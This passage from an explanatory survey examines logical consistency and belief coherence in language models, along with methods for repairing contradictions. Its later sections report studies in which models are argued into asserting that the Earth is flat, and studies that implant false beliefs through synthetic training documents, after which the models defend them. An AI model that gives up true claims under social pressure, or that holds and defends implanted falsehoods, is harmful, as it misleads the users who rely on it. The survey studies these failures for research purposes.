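| Llama 3.2, 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

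All the models did badly on negation, where they had to accept a word as the completion of either a sentence or its negation, but not both. They also did badly on mutually exclusive locations, such as Paris being in both France and Germany. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones on transitivity and on implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, a golden retriever is a mammal".

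A model can pass the implication test just by giving the condition a low probability, so comparing the probabilities of the condition and the conclusion directly is more informative. The smallest Gemma model gave the conclusion the higher probability in 64.7% of examples, and the largest in only 30.1%.

Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Larger models may have learned that people usually call a golden retriever a dog and seldom a mammal. If so, even the adjusted numbers partly measure word choice. The models also had no further training to answer questions truthfully, and the test covered only single-word completions.

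In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked complete questions instead. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a system from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 items, such as a pair of sentences or a medical research question with passages of evidence, had exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They took Qwen's probabilities both from its next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no" and from numbers it wrote when asked for them.

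| Measure | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of P(p) + P(¬p) from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "No" to both p and ¬p, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | not tested |

Here, "yes" means a probability above 0.5 and "no" means one below it. Jev came closest to obeying the axioms, but its violations were about five times as large as random variation between repeated questions would explain. If one label applies, the other two don't, so a label's probability should never exceed the probability that either of the others doesn't apply. Jev broke this kind of rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, compared with 14.5% for Qwen's next-token probabilities.

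Qwen's next-token probabilities erred towards "no" and its written numbers towards "yes". The next-token reading is very close to the yes-or-no version of Hofweber and colleagues' credence, so by that definition Qwen has badly incoherent beliefs. Its written numbers are less than half as far off on average. Anyone making a claim about a model's coherence therefore has to state how they obtained the probabilities.

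Li, He and Li switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning and tested no other general-purpose model. They cite a separate study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a sentence and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. They also point out that a system could pass all their checks by giving each label a probability of 1/3, regardless of the item.

### Betting against a model

Checking one rule at a time can miss conflicts that involve many probabilities. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti provides a test for the whole set. The test treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and lets a trader buy or sell any of these bets. The probabilities are coherent exactly when the trader cannot make a Dutch book, which is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

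Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to forecasts of share prices. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. A trader can buy bets on the two separate ranges for a total of 0.7833 and sell a bet on the combined range for 0.8167. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps about 0.033 whatever the return is.

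To score a set of forecasts, they compute the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per unit staked:

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here bᵢ is the stake on event i (negative for a bet against it), pᵢ is the model's probability, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The score is also the smallest ε such that changing each probability by at most ε can make the whole set coherent. In the example, the score is about 0.011, because three changes of that size close the gap of 0.033.

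They gave 15 models the recent returns of a share and asked about 14 possible events on the next trading day, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the conditions for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions that linked two shares or several days made its forecasts less coherent. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had the same effect, and some of them multiplied the guaranteed profit by about ten. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs. Randomness was therefore not the main cause of the incoherence. When they asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence nearly disappeared. The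 model could evidently produce a coherent set of numbers when asked about the events together, but its separate answers did not come from one such set.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that training on text predictably causes this kind of incoherence. Suppose one author always asserts p, another always denies it, and they write equally often but in different styles. A perfect text predictor might then give p a probability of 0.6 after a question in the first style and 0.4 after the same question in the second. A trader who buys a bet on p at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6 makes 0.2 whether or not p is true. One objection is that the predictor is reasonable, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of wording is no evidence about p, so a model that answers questions should ignore it.

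His experiments also show how a model can become coherent without becoming well informed. He trained small models against a program that searched for profitable bets. This cut the profit from negated questions by a factor of about 100, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative probabilities until he added a term that rewarded accurate confidence. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model became almost certain about most questions. If a model always gives p a probability of 1 and ¬p a probability of 0, no set of bets on that pair can guarantee a profit, even if p is false.

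## Do language models deny what follows from their own answers?

Language models sometimes deny what follows from their own answers, but published inconsistency rates overstate how often. Many tests count denying a consequence together with staying silent about it and changing an answer when only the wording changes. Silence about a consequence is not a contradiction. In a 2026 test of GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on, 47 groups of answers counted as inconsistent, but in 40 of them the only errors were wrongly saying that the answer could not be determined.

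### Questions containing "not"

In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave BERT and similar models pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and found that the models often filled both blanks with "fly". This is weak evidence that BERT encoded contradictory claims about birds, because it could only rank words and could not leave a blank empty, and adding "not" barely changed the ranking.

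Models from 2026 still have trouble with "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions about facts, logic puzzles and images from six existing collections and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so Paris was now a correct answer and Madrid a wrong one. Eight models each answered the two versions separately. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study. When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

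If we take its answers literally, a model that answers "Madrid" both times asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that it isn't. This conflict doesn't depend on a background rule or on the model's silence. But the negated question is strange, and a person might assume that "not" was a slip and answer the question the speaker probably meant. The question can look like a mistake even though Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous.

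Their study of the models' internals points to a different explanation. In four open-weight models, "not" weakened the components that retrieve "Madrid", strengthened those that retrieve the type of answer (a city), and activated others that favour a particular alternative, such as Paris. When the researchers removed the typical effect of "not" from one model's activations at the end of the prompt, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

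On this account, the model only makes the usual answer less likely, sometimes by too little, without working out which answer the question excludes. This fits the finding that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also failed more often when the answer they had to avoid was the one they usually gave to negated questions. So a second "Madrid" probably shows that the model mishandled "not", rather than that it disbelieves its first answer.

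A negated yes-or-no question such as "Is it not probable that…?" can sound like an invitation to agree. To avoid nudging the model towards "yes", *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) instead pairs "Is it true that…?" with "Is it false that…?".

### One inference in several forms

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which changes to a question cause trouble. They wrote 350 base questions and four reformulations of each. One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. Its reformulations are:

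- contrapositive: the rule becomes "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining";
- double negation: the question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?";
- negation flip: the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?", so the correct answer changes to "no";
- passive voice: the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?", which leaves the logic alone.

The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A group of five questions counted as consistent only if the model answered all five correctly. This measures accuracy on linked questions more than consistency, since a model would fail if its five answers were all wrong but consistent with each other. But the models answered at least 92.9% of the base questions correctly, so a failed group usually contained both right and wrong answers.

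Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Base questions correct | Groups consistent | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
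| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had the largest gap between accuracy and consistency, answering 98.9% of base questions correctly but only 60.3% of groups consistently. It answered passive-voice versions almost perfectly and made the most errors on the contrapositive, so rewording alone doesn't explain the gap. Chance doesn't explain it either, since the margin of error for 350 groups is about 5 percentage points and the researchers used the setting that makes a model's output least random. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the passive voice was about as hard as the logical changes, so their failures may have little to do with logic.

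GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% both with and without reasoning, but the kinds of failure differed between the two. The next table gives the number of inconsistent groups in each category, out of 50.

| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| "Every" and "some" | 4 | 40 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
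| De Morgan's laws | 0 | 0 |
| Several-step inferences | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Without reasoning, more than half of the failures involved nested negation, with questions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A wrong "no" contradicts the model's answer to the direct question, but it can come from losing count of the negations, and some questions had three. Reasoning cut these failures from 25 to 3, which suggests that the model had misread the questions rather than changed its answer about cats. Simply telling the models to think step by step had almost no effect on their overall scores.

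With reasoning, nearly all the failures were on questions with "every" and "some". GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions, which was wrong according to the answer key, and got the other 131 right, so it never denied a correct conclusion in this category. In knowledge-base terms, its answers weren't closed, but they didn't contradict each other.

Gu and Chen call these answers overcautious. Some could be defensible, depending on what the questions assumed. "Every penguin flies" entails "some penguin flies" only if penguins exist, so an answer key that assumes they exist would mark a careful "Cannot be determined" as wrong.

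Most of these questions also supply their own premises, so they test whether a model draws conclusions from sentences it has just read. Only some, such as those about cats, test what it learned in training.

### Tests that allow only yes or no

Older tests often didn't let models answer "Cannot be determined". *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open-weight models, all long out of date, on medical specialists. Its questions were built from Wikidata facts such as "a paediatric surgeon is a surgeon" and "a surgeon is a medical specialist". They were grouped into 119 clusters, and all the questions in a cluster should receive the same answer. For example, a model should say "yes" both to "Is a surgeon a medical specialist?" and to "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?"

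The researchers counted a cluster as inconsistent if a model's answers to it were mixed. The rate ranged from 9% for Mistral-7B to 41% for the smallest of three models from Google. If a model got a whole cluster wrong, they called the cluster "incomplete" instead, because the model might lack the fact. This distinction between ignorance and contradiction is useful, but it misses some cases of ignorance, because a model that guesses will usually give mixed answers, which count as a contradiction.

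The models did worst on properties that subclasses should inherit from their class, and at least 36% of those clusters were inconsistent. The questions in one cluster are whether a surgeon's field is surgery, whether an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon is a surgeon, and whether an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon's field is surgery. A model that answers "yes", "yes" and "no" has denied a consequence of its own answers. But the "no" could also mean that the field is more precisely orthopaedic paediatric surgery.

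In another case, a model replied that an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon might work in infection control, although it wouldn't be their main field. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues concede that the reply was technically correct, but they marked it as inconsistent because the same model had given a plain "no" to many similar questions. The inconsistency in this case was a change in how strictly the model read the question.

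*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in which a model may respond inconsistently when a query is reworded without changing its meaning. This inconsistency alone shows only that the response depends on the wording.

### Moral answers translated into logic

A model that writes free text can hedge or decline to take a side, but someone then has to decide what it has asserted. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used four dilemmas of their own to study moral judgements from three small open-weight models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). In one dilemma, a woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store.

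For each dilemma, the researchers wrote three prompts that appealed to duties, three to outcomes, and three to good character. Every prompt ended with "Is this morally correct?" AI agents and human annotators then translated the responses into modal logic, which has symbols for "possibly", "necessarily", "obligatory" and "permitted". The researchers compared responses only within the same model, dilemma and type of appeal.

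They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That is seven out of nine pairs of responses, all about the woman with dementia and all to prompts about duties. Across all 108 pairs, their tables show 19 conflicts, or about 18%.

Even 18% is probably too high, judging by the three examples they work through in detail, all from Llama.

- The woman with dementia: one response makes the right choice depend on motives and consequences. The other makes it depend on weighing honesty against protection from harm, with an eye to long-term effects. These criteria differ, but both responses could be true, and the researchers themselves conclude only that the statements "do not completely align". The prompts differed too, since "this" meant lying in one and telling the truth in the other.
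- A library budget: one response calls it morally correct to fund small branches, and another says that favouring busy branches could be justifiable. The conflict arises because the translation of the first response makes funding small branches an obligation. If it is only permitted, both responses can stand.
- An employee who has broken company rules: one response says that dismissal may be the only correct option if the company allows no exceptions. The other says that it is crucial to explore alternatives first. These conflict only on the assumption that enforcing the policy rules out exploring alternatives, but a manager could explore them and then dismiss the employee.

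None of these examples shows a model denying a consequence of what it wrote. Llama's emphasis did shift with the framing of the question, but each prompt received only one response, so the study can't separate the effect of framing from variation between responses to the same prompt.

In the library example, the formula committed the model to more than its words did. A formula can also leave out conclusions that readers would draw from the words. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that the conclusions people draw from a text differ systematically from those that follow logically, so a misleading claim can pass a logical check.

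### Basic beliefs under argument

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models would hold on to five well-established claims: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The study used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

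The user offered no evidence against the claim itself. A typical line of attack on the later models went like this:

1. The user states that the Earth is flat, and the model disagrees.
2. The user gets the model to concede that it learned everything from data it can't check.
3. The user argues that a system in this position can't justify rejecting any particular claim.
4. The user asks the model to suspend judgement about the Earth's shape, or to agree that it is flat.

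Every model gave in on at least one path. The 2025 models typically gave in within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough. Some of the 2026 models resisted those appeals but gave in to sceptical arguments or to criticism of how they were arguing.

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it either endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement. Only endorsement denies what the model said earlier, but the published results don't separate the two. A DeepSeek model and GPT-4o both wrote "The Earth is flat", and GPT-4o went on to explain horizons and sunsets on that basis. It is unclear how common such denials were, because one failure in five runs was enough to count and the results don't include frequencies.

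Changing one's mind isn't a contradiction if one withdraws the earlier assertion. In Restall's account of assertion and denial, a speaker who is shown a consequence they can't accept may withdraw a premise. These models could have rejected step 3 and still said that the Earth is round, since a speaker's inability to check their sources implies nothing about the Earth's shape. Their main mistake was to accept a consequence that didn't follow, which is almost the opposite of denying a real consequence.

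Some models may have made the false claim only to cooperate with the user. In one conversation, the final prompt was to state the false claim with "No caveats". The researchers excluded answers that the models marked as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model could treat the claim as hypothetical without saying so. They also didn't test people with the same conversations.

### When a model learns something new

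The tests so far use the answers a model already gives. Another kind of test makes the model assert something new, then checks its answers about the consequences. Unlike the Rex base, a neural network may still assert the consequences of its old answer, because it may have learned them separately.

Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether editing one fact in a language model also changes its answers about what follows from that fact. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests simple consequences, such as whether giving a man a new son also gives his daughter a brother. MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, uses questions that combine a changed fact with other facts. After an edit gives Britain a new prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Editing methods that worked well for the changed fact often failed on these questions.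 If a model names the new prime minister but the old one's spouse, and still answers correctly when asked who is married to whom, its answers contradict each other.

In the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in the same year, models mostly fail to state what follows from what they learned, rather than deny it. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't give A when asked about B. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. Models could reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt, so their difficulty was in using what they had learned in training.

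Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared three methods:

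- Prompting: instructions at the start of the conversation present the claim as true.
- Direct editing: a program called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that the model completes particular sentences differently.
- Training on synthetic documents: the model learns from 40,000 generated articles, textbooks and other texts in which the claim is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another language model judged whether each response better fitted the false claim or the truth. The scores exclude responses it found ambiguous.

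Prompting and synthetic documents usually made the model's answers fit the claim's consequences as well as the claim itself, unless the claim was absurd. Direct editing often changed only one aspect of the story. The task may partly explain this, because AlphaEdit works on single sentences and the researchers had to split long stories into many small edits.

When the researchers challenged the models, prompted models often abandoned the false claim, but models trained on synthetic documents usually defended it, even over four rounds of debate with a model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the model kept the false claim. When its reasoning covered both baking temperatures, it sometimes described 350°F as the common advice and still chose 450°F.

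Some of the consequences may have appeared directly in the synthetic documents, because these were based on a long description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications. This is less likely for remote consequences. For instance, training a model on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

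The consequences of a new claim are also not always clear. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the Earth's year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues used long descriptions partly to settle such questions, which a single changed sentence leaves open. It isn't fair to count an answer as inconsistent in a test when the new claim doesn't determine it.

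The clearest contradiction in the study involved the same false law. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law. Neither an ambiguous rule nor an oddly worded question explains this contradiction.

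## What can be done about a contradiction?

An editor who finds a contradiction in a knowledge base can delete sentences until it disappears, or keep them all and restrict what can be inferred from them. Both approaches are decades older than language models. To make language models more consistent, researchers have either trained them to give compatible answers or corrected the answers afterwards.

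### Which sentence should go?

The Rex base with f added has one minimal inconsistent subset, made up of all four sentences (d, d→m, m→¬f and f). Deleting any one of them restores consistency, so there are four possible repairs.

Suppose the base also contains g ("Rex has gills") and m→¬g. It now has two minimal inconsistent subsets, one about fish and one about gills, and both contain d and d→m. An editor can break both by deleting d alone or d→m alone. An editor who keeps d and d→m has to delete either f or m→¬f, and either g or m→¬g, which gives four more repairs with two deletions each.

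All six count as repairs if the only requirement is to delete nothing needlessly. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) distinguishes such repairs from cardinality repairs, which make the fewest changes. Here only the two single deletions are cardinality repairs. Preferring them treats f and g as two separate pieces of evidence that Rex is not a dog, which is sensible if f and g come from independent sources, but not if one careless editor added both.

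### Answering from every repair

If there is no reason to prefer one repair over another, a system can limit its answers to those that follow from every repair. The next table shows what follows from each repair of the Rex base plus f.

| Deleted sentence | Is Rex a dog? | A mammal? | A fish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | no | no | yes |
| d→m | yes | no | yes |
| m→¬f | yes | yes | yes |
| f | yes | yes | no |

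No column has the same answer in every row, so the system answers none of the three questions. It can still assert that Rex is a dog or a fish, which follows from every repair. If the base also stored b ("Rex is brown"), every repair would keep it. The system would then answer that Rex is brown without also answering that he isn't, so the contradiction about fish would no longer affect questions about colour.

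Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki introduced this method for databases in 1999, under the name consistent query answering. They keep the constraints fixed and repair only the stored facts. Chomicki's table lists two salaries for Gates, 20 million and 30 million, and one for Grove, 10 million. Each of the two repairs keeps one of Gates's salaries. An ordinary query for people who earn at most 25 million returns both names, but only Grove is in the answer under both repairs. A query for people who earn at least 10 million returns both names under either repair, because both of Gates's salaries are above 10 million.

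Building every repair quickly becomes impractical. If n people each have two conflicting salaries, there are 2ⁿ repairs, which is more than a billion for thirty people. For some queries, a program can avoid building the repairs by rewriting the query. To find people who certainly earn at least 10 million, it looks for names with a salary entry of at least 10 million and no entry below 10 million. For harder queries, *A SAT-based System for Consistent Query Answering* (2019) uses a satisfiability solver.

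An ordinary database doesn't explode even without these precautions. As Chomicki points out, the program that answers queries never uses the constraints as premises, so it can't derive a contradiction from the two salaries.

### Keeping a record of reasons

A truth maintenance system stores the assumptions behind each conclusion. Johan de Kleer published a well-known version in 1986, which labels every conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. For the enlarged Rex base, the labels are:

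- m rests on {d, d→m}.
- ¬f rests on {d, d→m, m→¬f}.
- f rests on {f}, because it is itself an assumption.

Since f and ¬f can't both be true, the system combines their labels and records that the four assumptions can't all hold. It thus finds the minimal inconsistent subset as a by-product of its ordinary derivations. From then on it ignores any conclusion that needs all four.

The labels also show what else must change after a repair. If the editor withdraws d, m loses its only support and the system withdraws it too. If the base also contained "Rex has fur" and "anything with fur is a mammal", m would have a second label and the system would keep it. A language model has no such record, which is one reason editing one fact can leave its old consequences in place.

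### Logics that don't explode

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not entail everything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*. The best-known paraconsistent logic for computing comes from the philosopher Nuel Belnap, who imagined a computer that receives information from sources that may disagree. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) explains that Belnap's four truth values describe what the computer "has been told" about a sentence: that it is true, that it is false, both, or nothing.

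In this logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least told true whenever all its premises are. Suppose the computer has been told that Rex is a fish and that he isn't, but nothing about his colour. Then f and ¬f are both at least told true, but b is not, so the contradiction doesn't entail b.

The same values also block some useful inferences. Modus ponens is no longer valid, as in Levesque's logic of explicit belief. A computer that has been told both d and ¬d counts both d and d→m as at least told true, even if it has been told nothing about m. A designer can avoid the problem by treating each arrow as an instruction to draw a conclusion. From d and f, the program then marks "mammal" as true, "fish" as both true and false, and "brown" as unknown. This reports the conflict accurately, but a user who needs to know whether Rex is a fish still has to resolve it.

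### Choosing a repair by weight

Weights can help with that decision. Suppose a language model's answers are that Rex is a dog (confidence 0.9), a mammal (0.8) and a fish (0.6). Two rules, each with weight 1, state that if Rex is a dog, he is a mammal (d→m), and if he is a mammal, he is not a fish (m→¬f). Reversing an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The task is to find the truth assignment with the lowest total penalty.

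| Dog | Mammal | Fish | Reversed answers | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| true | true | false | 0.6 | 0 | **0.6** |
| true | false | true | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| true | false | false | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| false | true | true | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| false | true | false | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| false | false | true | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| false | false | false | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |

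Dropping "fish" loses the least weight, 0.6. The next best option is to keep all three answers and break the rule that mammals are not fish. If that rule had a weight of only 0.5, breaking it would be the best choice. Computer scientists call this problem weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT, and solvers can handle it without listing every row.

Unlike consistent query answering, the method always chooses one repair. If a model gave two birthplaces for Ann with equal confidence, two repairs would tie and a solver would return one of them, although it would be more honest to give no birthplace.

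### BeliefBank

In 2021, Kassner and colleagues applied this kind of repair to a language model with BeliefBank, the store of past answers whose consistency score was discussed earlier. The model, Macaw, answered yes-or-no questions and gave a confidence for each answer. Macaw itself stayed unchanged. People had selected and checked the rules. After each batch of questions, a MaxSAT solver searched for the lowest-penalty repair of all the answers so far and updated the store.

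A second mechanism, feedback, added three stored answers to the start of each new question. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the question included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. Feedback worked best with stored answers that would conflict with a possible answer to the new question.

The test covered 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The next table gives the results after the last batch. F1 is an accuracy score that combines the share of true statements the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

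| System | F1 | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| with random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| with relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| with the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| with relevant reminders and the solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver could improve accuracy so much because nearly all of Macaw's errors were false statements that it accepted as true. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. It also accepted that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. The solver resolved the conflict between "plant" and "vertebrate" by rejecting "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have created a conflict with "tree".

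The design of the test partly explains the gain in accuracy, however. People labelled only the statements that no other statement implied, and Kassner and colleagues worked out the remaining labels using the same rules that the solver enforced. A test with independently checked answers would have been harder.

Adding up penalties can also go wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several rules counted such answers as weak evidence that a rat is a cat. Together, these rules outweighed both the original answer and a strong rule against a rat being a cat, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

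### REFLEX

BeliefBank could enforce only the rules that people had given it. REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Models with Rationality*, removes this restriction by having the language model generate rules for each question:

1. Turn every possible answer into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
2. Ask the model for sentences that would together entail each statement, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
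3. Ask the model whether it believes each of these sentences, and whether they really entail the statement.
4. Repeat the process for the new sentences, and add the negation of every sentence with a rule that exactly one of the two is true.
5. Use a MaxSAT solver to find the cheapest consistent repair.

The model at first accepted both statements and was more confident in the one about spiders. The solver rejected that one because it conflicted with other statements the model accepted. A typical question produced more than 350 sentences and rules.

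The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, with a model of 11 billion parameters called Entailer.

| Question set | Consistency, model alone (%) | Consistency, REFLEX (%) | Accuracy, model alone (%) | Accuracy, REFLEX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

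Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy hardly changed. Of 50 wrong answers the researchers examined, about 30% involved a missing rule and about 30% a false belief that the solver failed to correct. In one case, the model had high confidence that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver replaced a correct answer with the claim that deltas always provide fresh water. About 10% involved bad rules, such as inferring that spiders use trickery to catch prey because some animals do.

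REFLEX also converts costs into probabilities. Each truth assignment gets the weight e^(−cost), and its probability is its share of the total weight. In the Rex example, the lowest-cost assignment has a probability of only 30%, and the next most probable, in which Rex is a dog, a mammal and a fish, has 20%. So the most probable assignment can still be more likely wrong than right.

### Training on the repaired answers

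BeliefBank and REFLEX leave the language model as it was. Deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues published in 2024, uses the repair to change the weights. In its fully automatic form it works as follows:

1. The model writes a collection of claims, the seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true.
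4. A program considers all ways of marking a seed and its related statements true or false, discards those that violate the implications or contradictions, and keeps the most probable one.
5. Further training makes the model more likely to produce the statements marked true. For fact-checking, it also learns to label the others false.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the seed "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" and 0.9 to a contradicting statement it writes, "Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan". Marking both true would score highest, at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but the contradiction rules this out. Marking only the seed true scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and marking only the second statement true scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The program therefore marks the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

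Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a collection of claims to label true or false. They also used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", and counted how often the model called both true.

| Method | Accuracy on CREAK (%) | Pairs with both called true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| examples in the prompt, no training | 71.7 | 34.4 |
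| training on the seeds only | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| full method | 83.5 | 19.2 |
| full method without step 4 | 77.5 | not reported |

The full method cut the number of contradictory pairs by almost half, but training on the seeds alone cut it by nearly as much. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on claims the model already rated as likely, without any reasoning about implications. Step 4 seems to matter once the model adds related statements. Accuracy was 6 points lower without it, though results varied by about 3 points between runs.

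Deductive closure training helped more with conclusions the model had failed to draw. After ordinary training on sentences that named a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%. On a similar test with people and descriptions, it raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 10.7%.

### Putting the rules into the training objective

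The models in these experiments are long obsolete, but newer methods develop the same ideas. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train a model directly on logical rules. They add a penalty that shrinks as the model's probabilities come closer to satisfying a rule. Suppose a model gives "Rex is a dog" a probability of 0.9 and "Rex is a mammal" 0.3. If we treat the two as independent, the probability of breaking d→m is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the rule holds with probability 0.37. A penalty of this kind is

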